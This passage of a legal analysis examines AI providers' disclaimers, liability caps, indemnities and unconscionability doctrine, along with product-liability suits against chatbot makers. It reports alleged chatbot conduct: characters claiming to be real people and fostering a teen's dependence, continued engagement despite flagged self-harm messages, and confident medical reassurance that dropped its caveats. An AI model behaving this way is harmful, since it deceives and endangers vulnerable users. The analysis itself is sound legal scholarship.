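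These differences don't explain everything, since the courts also disagree about what it means to know that an answer needs checking. In Cason's view, a reader who knows this does not take the answer as a statement of fact. The Munich judges assumed that readers knew it and still held Google responsible. Their view is more convincing when the person harmed never saw the warning. Someone can lose a tenancy or a contract over a false accusation that nobody quite believes, if a few readers decide not to take the risk.

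### American suits since *Walters*

The conservative activist Robby Starbuck is suing Google, alleging that its AI tools made false statements about him. On 24 July 2026, Google lost its bid to have the case dismissed (Leonard, 2026, *Google Ordered to Defend Robby Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit*). The ruling is an early step and does not mean that Google's disclaimers will fail. Cason let Walters's suit past the same stage in January 2024 and ruled against him 16 months later.

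Starbuck is also trying to prove actual malice with a chatbot's alleged disclosures about its maker, a theory that Calvert (2026) calls "sensational" in *Defamation by AI Hallucination*. If Starbuck relies on what a chatbot wrote about Google, he will have to explain why that output is trustworthy when the output about him was not. Google would have a difficulty too, since the more firmly it insists that nobody should believe its chatbot, the more it undermines its marketing. A dated complaint to Google about a specific false statement, which the chatbot then repeated, would be better evidence of what the company knew.

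A bystander may turn out to have agreed to the company's terms. Jeffery Battle, an American veteran, sued Microsoft because its Bing search engine had mixed him up with a convicted terrorist of nearly the same name. In October 2024 a federal judge in Maryland sent his claim to private arbitration because he had accepted Microsoft's terms as a user of its services, even though those terms had nothing to do with how strangers came to read about him.

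## Contract terms that put the risk on users

Jeffery Battle could not have his case heard in court because he had accepted Microsoft's terms, regardless of what he knew about Bing's errors. The fourth premise of the notice argument is about agreements like his, which can bind people who learned nothing from them. Whether users agreed at all depends mostly on the design of the sign-up page. If they did, the fairness of the terms decides who pays, because a court can refuse to enforce terms that are too unfair.

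### What users agree to

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft all offer their consumer services "as is", with no promises about quality. OpenAI does not warrant that its service will be accurate or free of errors. Google (2026) mentions its reputation for "useful, reliable services" in its US terms, in force since 30 July, but disclaims any warranty of reliability in the same clause. Microsoft (2025) puts "the entire risk" on the user in the Services Agreement that covers Copilot.

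In their terms, companies also tell users to check the output. OpenAI says users "must evaluate" output before using or sharing it, with human review where appropriate. Anthropic tells people not to rely on any output without independently confirming it, which taken literally covers even recipes and film recommendations. Hardly anyone will comply, because checking everything usually takes more effort than the AI saves, but after a loss the company can still point out that the user ignored the terms. Google's instruction is easier to follow because it covers only professional advice.

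OpenAI goes further for output about other people. Its terms forbid using that output for decisions that could materially affect the person, such as those about jobs, housing or credit. A landlord who turned away an applicant because of a false answer from ChatGPT would have broken this rule, but the applicant, who has no contract with OpenAI, could hardly enforce it.

Each company then caps what it will pay. OpenAI's limit is the user's fees for the previous 12 months or $100, whichever is greater. Anthropic's is six months' fees or $100, and Google's is 12 months' fees or $200. Microsoft's is one month's fee, or $10 if the service is free. A new version of the agreement took effect on 30 September 2026, but Microsoft (2026) lists no change to the cap in its summary of the revisions. The most that a user could recover therefore depends on the plan:

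| Company | Free user | One month into a $20 plan | After a year at $20 a month | After a year at $200 a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $100 | $100 | $240 | $2,400 |
| Anthropic | $100 | $100 | $120 | $1,200 |
| Google | $200 | $200 | $240 | $2,400 |
| Microsoft | $10 | $20 | $20 | $200 |

Most users would get less, because the companies also exclude some kinds of loss entirely. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft exclude consequential losses, which follow from using the service, such as a tax penalty caused by a wrong answer. Anthropic also excludes direct losses, so its cap matters only if a court refuses to enforce that exclusion. Of the four, only Google states in its liability clause that the limits don't apply to gross negligence or wilful misconduct.

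An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's losses and legal costs. OpenAI and Google ask for one only from businesses, while Anthropic asks for one from every user, as does Microsoft (2025) in its Copilot terms of 24 October 2025. These indemnities have no cap. If Frederick Riehl had received the false story about Mark Walters from Claude or Copilot under these terms, and Walters had sued the provider, the wording, read literally, would have required Riehl to pay the provider's legal fees. A court would probably resist that reading, since judges usually require very clear wording before making one party pay for another's carelessness.

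The companies differ most on where disputes go. Anthropic sends them to courts in San Francisco, and Google sends them to courts in Santa Clara County. OpenAI and Microsoft bar class actions and require arbitration, in which a private arbitrator replaces the judge and jury. OpenAI's users can opt out of arbitration within 30 days of opening an account, and they can always bring an individual claim in a small-claims court. If 25 or more people with the same lawyers bring similar claims within 90 days, OpenAI's arbitrators hear them in batches of up to 50.

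### Unconscionability

Between 1957 and 1962, Ora Lee Williams bought household goods on instalments from a furniture shop in Washington, D.C. Under a clause in the small print, the shop kept its claim on every item until she had paid for all of them. She fell behind shortly after buying a $515 stereo, when she had paid about $1,400 of the $1,800 total, and the shop tried to take back everything.

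In *Williams v. Walker-Thomas Furniture* (1965), Judge J. Skelly Wright held for a federal appeals court that judges need not enforce such a bargain if one side had no "meaningful choice" and the terms unreasonably favoured the other. The court sent the case back for the trial judge to examine how the sale was made, without deciding whether the clause failed. Wright's two conditions became the standard account of unconscionability, the American doctrine that lets courts refuse to enforce grossly unfair terms.

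The first condition, procedural unconscionability, covers surprise, such as a clause buried in small print, and oppression, such as a contract that the customer cannot negotiate or realistically refuse. The second, substantive unconscionability, concerns the content of the clause. Judges look for terms so harsh or one-sided that no fair reason explains them, so a bad deal alone isn't enough.

Section 2-302 of the Uniform Commercial Code sets out the doctrine of unconscionability. A judge can refuse to enforce the whole contract, strike out one clause or limit its effect, and must assess fairness as of when the parties made the agreement. California has a nearly identical statute that covers all contracts, which is relevant because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all choose California law in their terms. Microsoft's terms apply the law of each American user's home state.

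Most states require both kinds of unfairness, in the process and in the terms, and California weighs them on a sliding scale. In the leading California case, *Armendariz v. Foundation Health Psychcare Services* (2000), an employer required its staff to arbitrate claims over dismissal and limited what they could win to lost wages, but remained free to take its own claims to court. The California Supreme Court refused to enforce the agreement. It explained that both kinds of unfairness must be present, but that the harsher the term, the less evidence of an unfair process a court needs, and vice versa. A court can therefore reject a very harsh clause even if it was prominent, or a mildly unfair one that the company hid well.

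Section 2-719(3) of the commercial code lets a company exclude liability for consequential losses unless doing so is unconscionable. The exclusion is presumptively unconscionable when consumer goods injure somebody, but not when the loss is commercial.

### One cap and three customers

Suppose somebody asks a free chatbot for the deadline to contest a tax bill, gets the wrong date and loses $5,000. The provider answers that the person used the chatbot at their own risk and is owed at most $100.

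The user has a moderate case that the contract was procedurally unfair. They couldn't negotiate, and California courts find at least some procedural unfairness in almost any take-it-or-leave-it contract. They were free to use a rival's chatbot, but the other three companies would have capped their liability at $10, $100 or $200. OpenAI prints its cap in capitals, so surprise is hard to prove. A Copilot user could argue surprise more strongly, because the $10 limit is not in the Copilot terms but in the separate Services Agreement, which is 14,268 words long and which Microsoft estimates takes 55 minutes to read.

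The user has a weak case on substance, because a company that provides answers for free can fairly refuse to be liable for $5,000 over them. California courts have enforced clauses that limit liability in this way. In *Lewis v. YouTube* (2015), YouTube deleted a woman's videos and then restored them without their comments and view counts. She could not claim damages because of the liability clause in YouTube's terms.

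A limit on liability isn't always enforceable just because the service is free. In 2018 Judge Lucy Koh, of the federal court in San Jose, let users of Yahoo's email sue over huge data breaches despite such a limit in the terms. She found they had plausibly argued that the clause was unconscionable, because it came near the end of a long document they couldn't negotiate and because, they alleged, Yahoo had known its security was inadequate when it asked them to carry the risk. The ruling was preliminary and the case later settled, but the decision suggests that a chatbot user challenging a similar clause would need evidence that the provider knew its system was bad at, say, tax deadlines and said only that it "can make mistakes".

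A paying customer has a better argument on substance. After a year at $20 a month, they could recover up to $240 from OpenAI, the full price, but only $20 from Microsoft, even if the service had been useless all year. But the customer's indemnity to Microsoft has no limit. The court in *Armendariz* objected to this kind of imbalance. Anthropic's terms are also unbalanced, since they let the company get an order against users for misuse without proving any damage, and users get no matching right.

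A judge can strike out the indemnity and leave the cap in place, so the imbalance doesn't necessarily help the customer. A stronger precedent is *Lhotka v. Geographic Expeditions* (2010), about a man who died climbing Kilimanjaro. The tour company's form limited his family's claim to the price of the trip. A California appeals court refused to enforce the arbitration agreement that contained the limit. The company had told its customers that other travel firms were no different, so it couldn't claim they had a choice. But the case concerned a death, and the same limit would look much less harsh for a purely financial loss. For such losses, the caps OpenAI and Google set for paying customers would probably hold, while Microsoft's is the most open to challenge of the four.

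A business that challenges such terms will usually lose, because it can read contracts, hire lawyers and sometimes negotiate, and because the commercial code doesn't presume that limits on commercial losses are unfair. Small firms occasionally win. In *A & M Produce v. FMC* (1982), a California farming company bought tomato-sorting equipment that couldn't keep up with the harvest. The seller had disclaimed its warranties and excluded consequential losses on a printed form. The court held both clauses unconscionable, partly because the farm had no experience with such machinery and the seller did.

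The cap can hurt a business more than a consumer, because the business has customers of its own. An airline that must compensate passengers for its chatbot's errors may recover only a year's fees or less from the company that supplied the model. Large customers sometimes get providers to take on risk. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, include a promise to indemnify businesses that build on its models against claims that the output infringes intellectual property. That promise doesn't cover a refund rule that a chatbot invents, but it makes it harder to argue that a provider cannot accept responsibility for what its model writes.

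Business versions don't always have milder warnings. In its 2024 terms for a workplace edition of Copilot, Microsoft told customers not to use it "for advice of any kind" and required them to indemnify the company.

### Promises that the small print cannot take back

Some customers don't need to prove that a term was unconscionable, because the company promised them something specific. Under section 2-313 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a seller creates an express warranty by stating a fact or making a promise about the goods that becomes part of the basis of the bargain. The seller doesn't have to use the word "warranty" or intend to give one, but opinions and sales talk don't count. Workado's claim that its AI detector was "98% accurate" would easily qualify, unlike the slogan "Taxes, reimagined".

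Under Section 2-316(1), a court should read a seller's promise and a disclaimer of that promise as consistent if it reasonably can. If it can't, the disclaimer has no effect. An "as is" clause can therefore remove the warranties that the law implies, but not a factual claim that the seller made.

In a hypothetical case, the maker of a tax assistant called Tern falsely advertises it as being as accurate as an accountant, but disclaims all accuracy in the contract. The company cannot reasonably reconcile the two statements, so the disclaimer does not cancel the advertised claim.

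A warranty claim may not be worth much. The commercial code lets a seller limit the remedy for breaking a warranty even when it can't disclaim the warranty itself. The basic measure of damages is the difference in value between what the seller promised and what the customer got. If Tern costs $20 a month but is worth $12, a customer who used it for a year recovers $96. A $4,000 tax penalty caused by a wrong answer is a consequential loss, which the terms exclude. To recover that, the customer has to argue that the exclusion is unconscionable.

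Under section 2-719(2), a customer can also claim the normal remedies if a limited one fails "of its essential purpose", for example when a seller promises only repairs and the repairs never work. Microsoft wrote its limits to apply even if the remedy fails in this way. Courts disagree about whether a separate exclusion of consequential losses still applies after such a failure.

A company can also try to keep its advertising out of the contract by stating that the written terms are the entire agreement, as OpenAI's terms and most others do. Under the parol evidence rule, which restricts the use of earlier statements to contradict a final written contract, a business buyer may be unable to rely on a slogan that the contract doesn't repeat. Many judges are more lenient with consumers, who have no reason to expect a form they never read to cancel the advertising that attracted them.

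The larger problem is that the code covers goods, and a chatbot is probably a service. Courts have often treated software as goods when a seller delivered a copy on a disk, but a chatbot customer gets only access. A court could apply the code's rules by analogy, or reach the same result through ordinary contract law, but the customer can't count on either.

The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Consumer Contracts*, which its members approved in 2022, avoids the problem by covering both goods and services. Under it, a business's standard terms can't override its earlier affirmations or promises by contradicting or unreasonably limiting them, and the contradiction can itself count as deceptive. It is the best available summary of American law for a customer who signed up because of a definite accuracy claim, but it isn't law until a court adopts it. Consumer advocates and many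 state attorneys general also opposed an earlier draft because it made it easy for businesses to show that customers had agreed to their terms.

Gizmodo traced Copilot's "entertainment purposes only" clause to Microsoft's terms of February 2023, which said the service was "for entertainment purposes". Microsoft added "only", and the advice not to rely on Copilot for anything important, in October 2025. "Legacy language" therefore doesn't fully describe the clause, because Microsoft had recently made it stricter. But a customer challenging the clause would still have to identify a promise to enforce, and most advertising for Copilot is too vague to be a warranty.

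### The case for letting companies write the terms

Companies defend standard terms mainly by arguing that they keep prices down. In *Carnival Cruise Lines v. Shute* (1991), a passenger slipped on a deck off Mexico, and the small print on her ticket required her to sue in Florida. The US Supreme Court enforced the clause, reasoning that passengers benefit from lower fares when the cruise line saves on lawsuits. The same argument applies to liability caps.

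Suppose a provider has 10 million subscribers paying $240 a year, and one in 10,000 of them loses $5,000 each year because of a wrong answer. Those 1,000 people lose $5 million in total, so compensating them fully would add 50 cents to each subscriber's yearly bill. If the contract caps liability at $240 per person, the provider pays $240,000, or about 2 cents per subscriber. The cap saves each subscriber about 48 cents a year but leaves each of the 1,000 people $4,760 short. Most subscribers would probably agree to pay the extra 48 cents.

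If one subscriber in 100 suffered such a loss, full compensation would cost each subscriber $50 a year, and many would rather accept the risk. Legal costs and claims from people who hadn't really relied on the answer would add to that. A provider can't pass these costs on to free users, so if it faced full liability it might withdraw the free version or refuse to discuss tax. Anthropic's terms say it would not offer its services without these limits. That may be true of a general assistant, whose makers can't predict what people will do with its answers, but the claim is much less convincing from a company that sells answers on one subject and has measured how often they are wrong.

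Defenders of standard terms also argue that customers are free to leave, so competition would punish harsh terms if enough customers compared them. In *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms*, Davidson, Muir and colleagues (2026) compared the terms of five AI providers with academic researchers in mind and found that some were substantially stricter than others. But competition cannot do much about terms that hardly anybody reads. In a well-known study of online software shops, Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen found that only one or two shoppers in a thousand opened the licence agreement.

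Even so, American courts seldom strike out these clauses. Both halves of the test are hard to meet, and a judge who finds a contract one-sided may still think that an adult who accepted a free or cheap service should be bound by it. Letting users opt out of arbitration will also help OpenAI in some courts, because the Ninth Circuit has treated a real chance to opt out as evidence of a fair process. Users cannot opt out of the cap, however.

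Many disputes never reach a judge. In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), the US Supreme Court held that federal law overrode California's rule against many class-action waivers, and companies have since been able to send consumers to arbitration one at a time. Few lawyers will take one person's case when the client can recover at most $100, so the cap and the class-action waiver each make a challenge to the other less likely.

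Courts have said little about caps on AI companies' liability. In September 2025, a mother who had sued the companion chatbot company Character.AI over harm to her son told a US Senate subcommittee that the company had tried to limit its liability to $100 because her son had accepted its terms at 15. The company denied claiming that the limit applied to her. Oliver Roberts, a lawyer who advises on AI, told Bloomberg Government that OpenAI's revised terms were a shift in liability, "but who knows if this is going to be sufficient".

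### Why the same clauses fail in Europe

Under the EU's Unfair Contract Terms Directive of 1993, consumers don't have to prove anything like unconscionability. A term that the parties didn't negotiate individually is unfair if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance to the consumer's detriment. An unfair term doesn't bind the consumer, but the rest of the contract stays in force if it can work without that term.

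The directive's annex of terms that may be unfair includes clauses that inappropriately limit a consumer's rights when the business performs badly, and clauses that steer disputes into certain kinds of arbitration. A $10 liability cap and a compulsory American arbitration clause would be at serious risk of being found unfair. The annex does not expressly list an unlimited indemnity from a private user, but such a term would be very hard to reconcile with the general test.

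Providers have a better defence for the warning itself. Courts may not review the fairness of a term that defines the main subject of the contract if it is in plain language. A provider could argue that it sells fallible answers and that "can make mistakes" just describes the product. A court might accept that and still strike down the cap on compensation, because the cap doesn't describe the product.

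The EU's Court of Justice ruled in *Banco Español de Crédito* (2012) that national judges may not narrow an unfair clause to make it fair, because a business would lose nothing by writing an excessive clause if courts still enforced it up to the legal limit. American judges, by contrast, can narrow an excessive clause and enforce what is left.

Under Germany's Civil Code, standard terms cannot exclude or limit liability for negligent injury to life, body or health, or for any loss caused by gross negligence. Courts also bar a business from excluding liability for negligently breaching its essential duties, although it may limit the amount to typical, foreseeable losses. A flat $100 cap without exceptions breaks these rules, and because German judges won't reduce an invalid clause to what the law allows, the company has no cap at all.

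The American terms repeatedly use the phrase "to the extent permitted by law", but it doesn't make an invalid clause enforceable. German courts generally regard the phrase as unclear because it leaves consumers to work out which parts of the clause are valid. Business customers get some of this protection too, because judges apply the general fairness test to contracts between companies and often look to the consumer rules for guidance.

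In the UK, the Consumer Rights Act 2015 uses the directive's fairness test and adds some fixed limits. A business that supplies a service to a consumer cannot exclude its duty to take reasonable care. It also cannot cap its liability so low that a customer who is due a refund can't recover the price paid. For example, a cap of one month's fee breaks that rule if the customer is entitled to a year's fees back. The Act also has a counterpart to the American express warranty that clearly covers services. Anything the business says or writes to the consumer about the service becomes a term of the contract if the consumer takes it into account, including when making decisions after signing up.

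The companies know this and write different terms for Europe. OpenAI has a separate set for the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, and Anthropic contracts with European consumers through an Irish company. In a summary of changes to its terms for France, Google explains that its monetary cap doesn't override a list of unlimited liabilities, and that business customers need not indemnify it for losses caused by its own negligence. Google still offers assistants and search in these countries, which weakens the claim that providers could not operate without the American clauses.

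European consumers rarely have to challenge the terms themselves. Consumer associations can sue over a clause before it has harmed anyone. In 2019, a Paris court struck out 38 clauses in the terms of Google's former social network, Google+, after the association UFC-Que Choisir sued. In the UK, the Competition and Markets Authority has been able since April 2025 to fine companies up to 10% of their worldwide turnover for breaking consumer law, including the rules on unfair terms. The Italian cases against DeepSeek, Mistral and NOVA AI concerned what the companies told users about errors. They led to better warnings but did not address the liability clauses.

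## Duties that neither a warning nor a contract can remove

Some duties are non-waivable, meaning that neither a warning nor the user's agreement removes them, even when the warning is honest and the terms are fair. The fifth premise of the notice argument relies on a company being able to pass its duty on to users. This is often possible for purely financial losses, but much less so for the duty not to injure people. American law has imposed non-waivable duties on hospitals and makers of machinery for decades, but courts have only begun to decide how far such duties cover chatbots.

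### The warning on the garbage truck

Product liability law makes manufacturers pay for injuries that their defective products cause. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998) treats a bad design and a bad warning as separate defects. Either defect exists if a reasonable alternative design or a reasonable warning would have reduced a foreseeable risk and the product isn't reasonably safe without it. An injured person can claim both defects for the same accident, and a good warning is a defense only to the warning claim.

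Under comment l to section 2 of the Restatement, a warning is not "a substitute for the provision of a reasonably safe design", because warnings may not reach people, and those who see them may be inattentive or have little motivation to comply. In the comment's example, a garbage collector loses his balance while jumping onto the back step of a moving truck, and the compacting blade severs his foot. The truck had a warning in large red letters to keep hands and feet away, but he can still sue over the design, because a warning cannot stop a man from slipping and a guard might have protected him. The experiments on AI warnings also suggest that warnings have these limits.

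The comment also contains the best argument for AI companies, which is that an adequate warning is normally enough when nobody can reasonably design a risk out of a product. No provider knows how to build a model that never makes mistakes, so a plaintiff who complains only that the chatbot was wrong should lose. The plaintiff has to name a change the company could have made.

Suppose a provider could have a second system check every answer about drug doses, at a cost of $5 million a year. If the check would prevent 40 injuries a year with an average loss of $300,000, it would save $12 million, and leaving it out looks unreasonable no matter how the disclaimer is worded. If it would prevent only 10, it would save $3 million, and a good warning may be enough. In real cases the parties will dispute every one of these numbers, but the comparison that matters is still between the cost of the check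 and the losses it would prevent.

Under section 18 of the same Restatement, disclaimers and waivers also do not bar valid claims over new products for harm to persons. If a chatbot is a product, a clause putting its use at the customer's "sole risk" has no effect on a claim for a physical injury. However, product liability mostly excludes purely financial losses. Someone who misses a tax deadline because of a wrong answer has to rely on contract law or the rules about careless statements, where disclaimers have much more force.

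### A release signed on the way into hospital

Some services also carry duties that customers cannot sign away. To get into a Los Angeles hospital that the University of California ran as a charity, Hugo Tunkl signed a form releasing it from liability for its employees' negligence, as long as it had chosen them carefully. He later sued over his treatment by two doctors, and his widow continued the case after his death. The jury found that he had known, or should have known, what the release meant, so he was on notice in every sense the notice argument requires.

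In *Tunkl v. Regents of the University of California* (1963), the California Supreme Court refused to enforce a patient's release of liability for negligence. Justice Mathew Tobriner listed six features of a contract that affects the public interest. The business is of a kind that the state regulates, provides something of great importance, and serves anyone who qualifies. It also has much more bargaining power than its customers, uses a standard form with no option to pay more for protection against negligence, and has the customer or their property under its control. A contract need not have all six. Tobriner reasoned that a patient who signs such a form does not really accept the risk voluntarily.

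A consumer chatbot has several of these features. Anyone can sign up, the terms are standard, and no provider offers to cover the user's losses for a higher fee. But the provider does not control the user the way a surgeon controls a patient on an operating table, and few people would call a general assistant a necessity. California courts have since enforced releases for gyms and other recreation, and a chatbot that drafts emails is closer to a gym than to a hospital. It becomes more like a hospital when the company invites people to upload their medical records.

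A 14-year-old girl with developmental disabilities drowned at a city swimming camp after her mother had signed a release. In *City of Santa Barbara v. Superior Court* (2007), the California Supreme Court held that even a release for recreation generally cannot cover gross negligence, an extreme departure from ordinary care. A chatbot user would therefore want evidence that the provider knew about a specific danger and did almost nothing about it.

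### Notices that called the characters fictional

Character.AI lets people talk to chatbots that play characters, and it reminded users in the chat window that everything the characters say is made up. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, began using it in April 2023 and died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google. She alleged that her son had become dependent on the app, that the characters imitated human hesitation and typing, and that many insisted they were real people.

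On 21 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of *Garcia v. Character Technologies* proceed. At that stage she had to assume that the allegations were true. The defendants argued that the app was a service and so outside product liability. Conway noted that courts generally don't treat ideas and words as products, but held that the app was a product so far as the claims arose from defects in its design. Garcia had alleged such defects, including that the app had no age checks and gave users no way to exclude indecent content.

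A notice that the characters are fictional does not address either complaint. Such a notice is meant to keep users from believing false statements, but the harm Garcia alleged did not depend on her son believing one. He could have known he was talking to a program and still become dependent on it.

In her ruling, Conway let the failure-to-warn claim proceed because Garcia said she would have kept her son off the app if she had known the danger. But Conway also set out two rules that can defeat such a claim. The first is that a plaintiff who never read the existing warning usually can't show that a better one would have changed anything, and the second is that a plaintiff who already knew the risk can't complain of not being told. An AI company could use both rules against ordinary users. Those who ignored the disclaimer under the text box lose under the first rule, and those who took it in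 may lose under the second. Users can respond to the first rule by arguing that the warning was too easy to miss, and many courts accept that argument. Still, these rules are why lawyers for injured users care so much about the design claim.

Garcia and the defendants agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court ruled on whether the design was defective, as Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* points out. Conway's ruling is one trial judge's decision at an early stage, and other courts are free to disagree.

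### OpenAI's terms and the death of Adam Raine

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025 after the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam, who had talked to ChatGPT about suicide for months. They allege that OpenAI's monitoring flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm and that nothing stopped the conversations. In their amended complaint in *Raine v. OpenAI*, they plead design defect and failure to warn as separate claims. They bring each claim under both strict liability, which applies however careful the company was, and negligence, which requires showing that it failed to take reasonable care.

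In its answer of 25 November 2025, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT caused Adam's death and said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). The company also relied on its contract, citing "unauthorized use" and its limited-liability clause, according to Stocktwits' *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit*. PC Gamer's *OpenAI says teen's 'misuse' of ChatGPT is to blame for his suicide* quotes the rule it invoked, which bars users from using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, told reporters that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act", according to ThePrint.

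The 100 messages are OpenAI's strongest defence. They were much more specific than a footer and appeared when they were needed. They bear directly on the warning claim, and a jury might also consider them a reasonable design. But the Raines can answer that a system able to detect the danger 100 times was also able to stop, and that repeating advice when it plainly isn't working is a weak substitute for stopping.

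The terms of use are a weak defence against the design claim. Product liability covers misuse that a company can foresee, and a company that writes a rule against a particular use has foreseen it. Adam was also a minor, and California lets minors cancel most contracts. A jury could still assign part of the fault to a user's conduct, but that would not make the usage policy a complete defence.

No court has yet tested these arguments at trial. The latest published ruling in the group of cases that includes *Raine*, at least among those widely reported, is procedural. On 3 February 2026, in the California Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), Judge Stephen Murphy ordered that *Raine* and other suits proceed together. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) counted twelve cases in May. By 1 December there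 were 33, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* describes families who are still learning whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible.

The Raines have one advantage under California law that Garcia did not have under the Restatement's approach. Since *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), once a plaintiff shows that a product's design caused the injury, the manufacturer has to prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks. The Raines would first have to convince a court that ChatGPT is a product.

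### The pastor who stayed in his recliner

The *Raine* and *Garcia* suits are about dependence and self-harm. Scott Winters, a Florida pastor, filed a suit on 22 July 2026 that is closer to the problem the warning "can make mistakes" is meant to address. He says that ChatGPT gave him wrong medical advice and he followed it. The account below comes from his lawyers' complaint, Tech Justice Law's *Winters v. OpenAI* (2026), which OpenAI has not had a chance to test at trial.

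Winters had been ill since 2022 and felt that his doctors had largely dismissed his symptoms. In October 2024 he asked ChatGPT why part of his thigh went numb. It gave several possible reasons and told him it was important to consult a healthcare provider. In February 2025 he asked about a prostate test. He alleges that ChatGPT interpreted the result, offered to help with a treatment plan and did not advise him to see a doctor. He says it gave fewer disclaimers the longer he used it.

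By the summer he was having dizzy spells. ChatGPT allegedly told him to stay in his recliner and move little, and said his condition would count as serious only after another eight to ten episodes. When he mentioned tenderness in his groin, it said this was "not something dangerous". On 13 July 2025 he nearly died of a pulmonary embolism, in which blood clots block the arteries of the lungs. He says his doctors thought his immobility had probably brought it on.

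OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that ChatGPT is not a doctor and that nobody should use it as a substitute for medical care, according to a Reuters report carried by ARY News as *ChatGPT advice kept man from seeking medical treatment* (2026). Pusateri added that blaming chatbots for people's medical decisions oversimplifies a bigger problem.

OpenAI has a decent case on the warning claim. Winters had seen the advice to consult a doctor and, according to his own complaint, relatives had urged him to get medical care. If he already knew he should see a doctor, another warning might not have changed what he did. The design claim is stronger, if he can prove the facts. OpenAI decides how its model behaves over a long conversation, and a system that gives the caveat to a stranger but drops it once it knows the patient's history does the reverse of what it should. A feasible alternative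 is easy to imagine, since the model was giving the disclaimer nine months earlier.

Winters has two large problems. He has to show that he would have gone to a doctor in time if ChatGPT had behaved differently, even though he had already lost faith in doctors. He also has to persuade the court that his complaint is about design, not words. Conway's distinction is easy to apply to an age check but hard to apply to a chatbot's medical advice, which is both the output of a design and a statement of ideas. If courts treat the advice as ideas, the rule that warnings cannot replace safe design will protect very few people who rely on wrong answers.

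Some plaintiffs are therefore adding claims that don't depend on the word "product". The parents of a man who died of an accidental overdose sued OpenAI in May 2026 over drug advice. Besides defective design and failure to warn, they allege a violation of the California statute that forbids AI products from suggesting that their advice comes from a licensed health professional, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice*.

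### A warned driver and a manufacturer share the blame

The clearest example of a jury weighing a warning against a design is a case against Tesla. In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car ran through a T-junction at about 60 miles an hour and hit a parked car, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

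McGee admitted at trial that he knew he was supposed to watch the road. Tesla argued that he was entirely to blame and pointed out that he had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's speed control. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla should have monitored drivers' attention better and stopped them from using Autopilot on roads it wasn't designed for. Drivers can ignore a warning more easily than a system that won't turn on when they are on those roads.

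In August 2025 the federal jury in *Benavides v. Tesla* found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It put the victims' losses at $129 million, so Tesla's share was about $42.6 million. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, bringing Tesla's total to about $242.6 million. In February 2026 Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial, leaving Tesla to appeal.

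The driver's knowledge reduced the compensation Tesla owed by two-thirds, or about $86.4 million, so the warnings had some legal effect even though they did not end the case. If the notice argument were right about duties of this kind, Tesla would have owed nothing.

Benavides Leon and Angulo were bystanders whom the jury did not blame, but the person a chatbot misleads is often the same person who ignored its warning. Suppose such a user loses $300,000 and a jury finds them 67% at fault. They would recover $99,000 in California but nothing in Florida, where since 2023 most claimants who are more than half to blame for their own injury get no damages. On the same loss, a warning that raises the user's share of the fault from 45% to 55% would save the company $165,000 in Florida but only $30,000 in California.

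### Software becomes a product in Europe

The European Union has settled by legislation much of what American courts are still deciding. Its new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) treats software, including AI systems, as a product and the company that develops it as the manufacturer. The rules apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to write them into national law. They exclude free open-source software that is not supplied commercially.

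Under the directive, no contract term may exclude or limit the manufacturer's liability to the injured person. According to its preamble, warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, and a manufacturer cannot escape liability simply by listing every conceivable side effect. Warnings still matter, because a court considers how the company presented the product when deciding what safety people were entitled to expect, and it can reduce the compensation if the victim was partly at fault.

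A judge may also presume a defect if the case is so technical that proving one would be excessively difficult and the injured claimant has shown that a defect is likely. This matters for chatbots because outsiders can hardly reconstruct why a model gave a particular answer.

But the directive covers only death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that isn't used only for work, and the loss of private data. It does not cover purely financial loss, discrimination or breaches of privacy. Neither Jake Moffatt, who sought to recover his air fare, nor the Munich publisher whose name Google's summary linked to a scam could have used it. Both would still depend on national law. In 2025, the European Commission withdrew its proposal for a separate directive that would have made ordinary negligence claims over AI easier.

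The directive may also fail to cover harm from wrong answers, because according to its preamble, information is not a product. The EU's Court of Justice had already taken this view under the old rules in *Krone* (2021). An Austrian newspaper column had recommended applying grated horseradish for two to five hours to treat rheumatic pain, when it should have said minutes. A reader left it on her ankle for about three hours and had a toxic skin reaction. The court held that the newspaper was not a defective product, because the bad advice was not part of the physical paper.

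A provider will surely argue that a chatbot's medical answer is like the newspaper column. An injured user can reply that the column was incorrect content in an ordinary newspaper, while a chatbot's purpose is to generate answers, so a tendency to generate dangerous ones is a fault in how the software works. The judges may not agree, but the user's argument seems better, because otherwise the directive would cover AI software while excluding the main thing that most of it does.

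### American bills and one American statute

California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, stops any company that developed, modified or used an AI system from blaming the system's autonomy for the harm it caused. The company can still dispute that its system caused the harm, argue that nobody could have foreseen it, or blame the user in part, so it can still make most of the argument that it warned the user.

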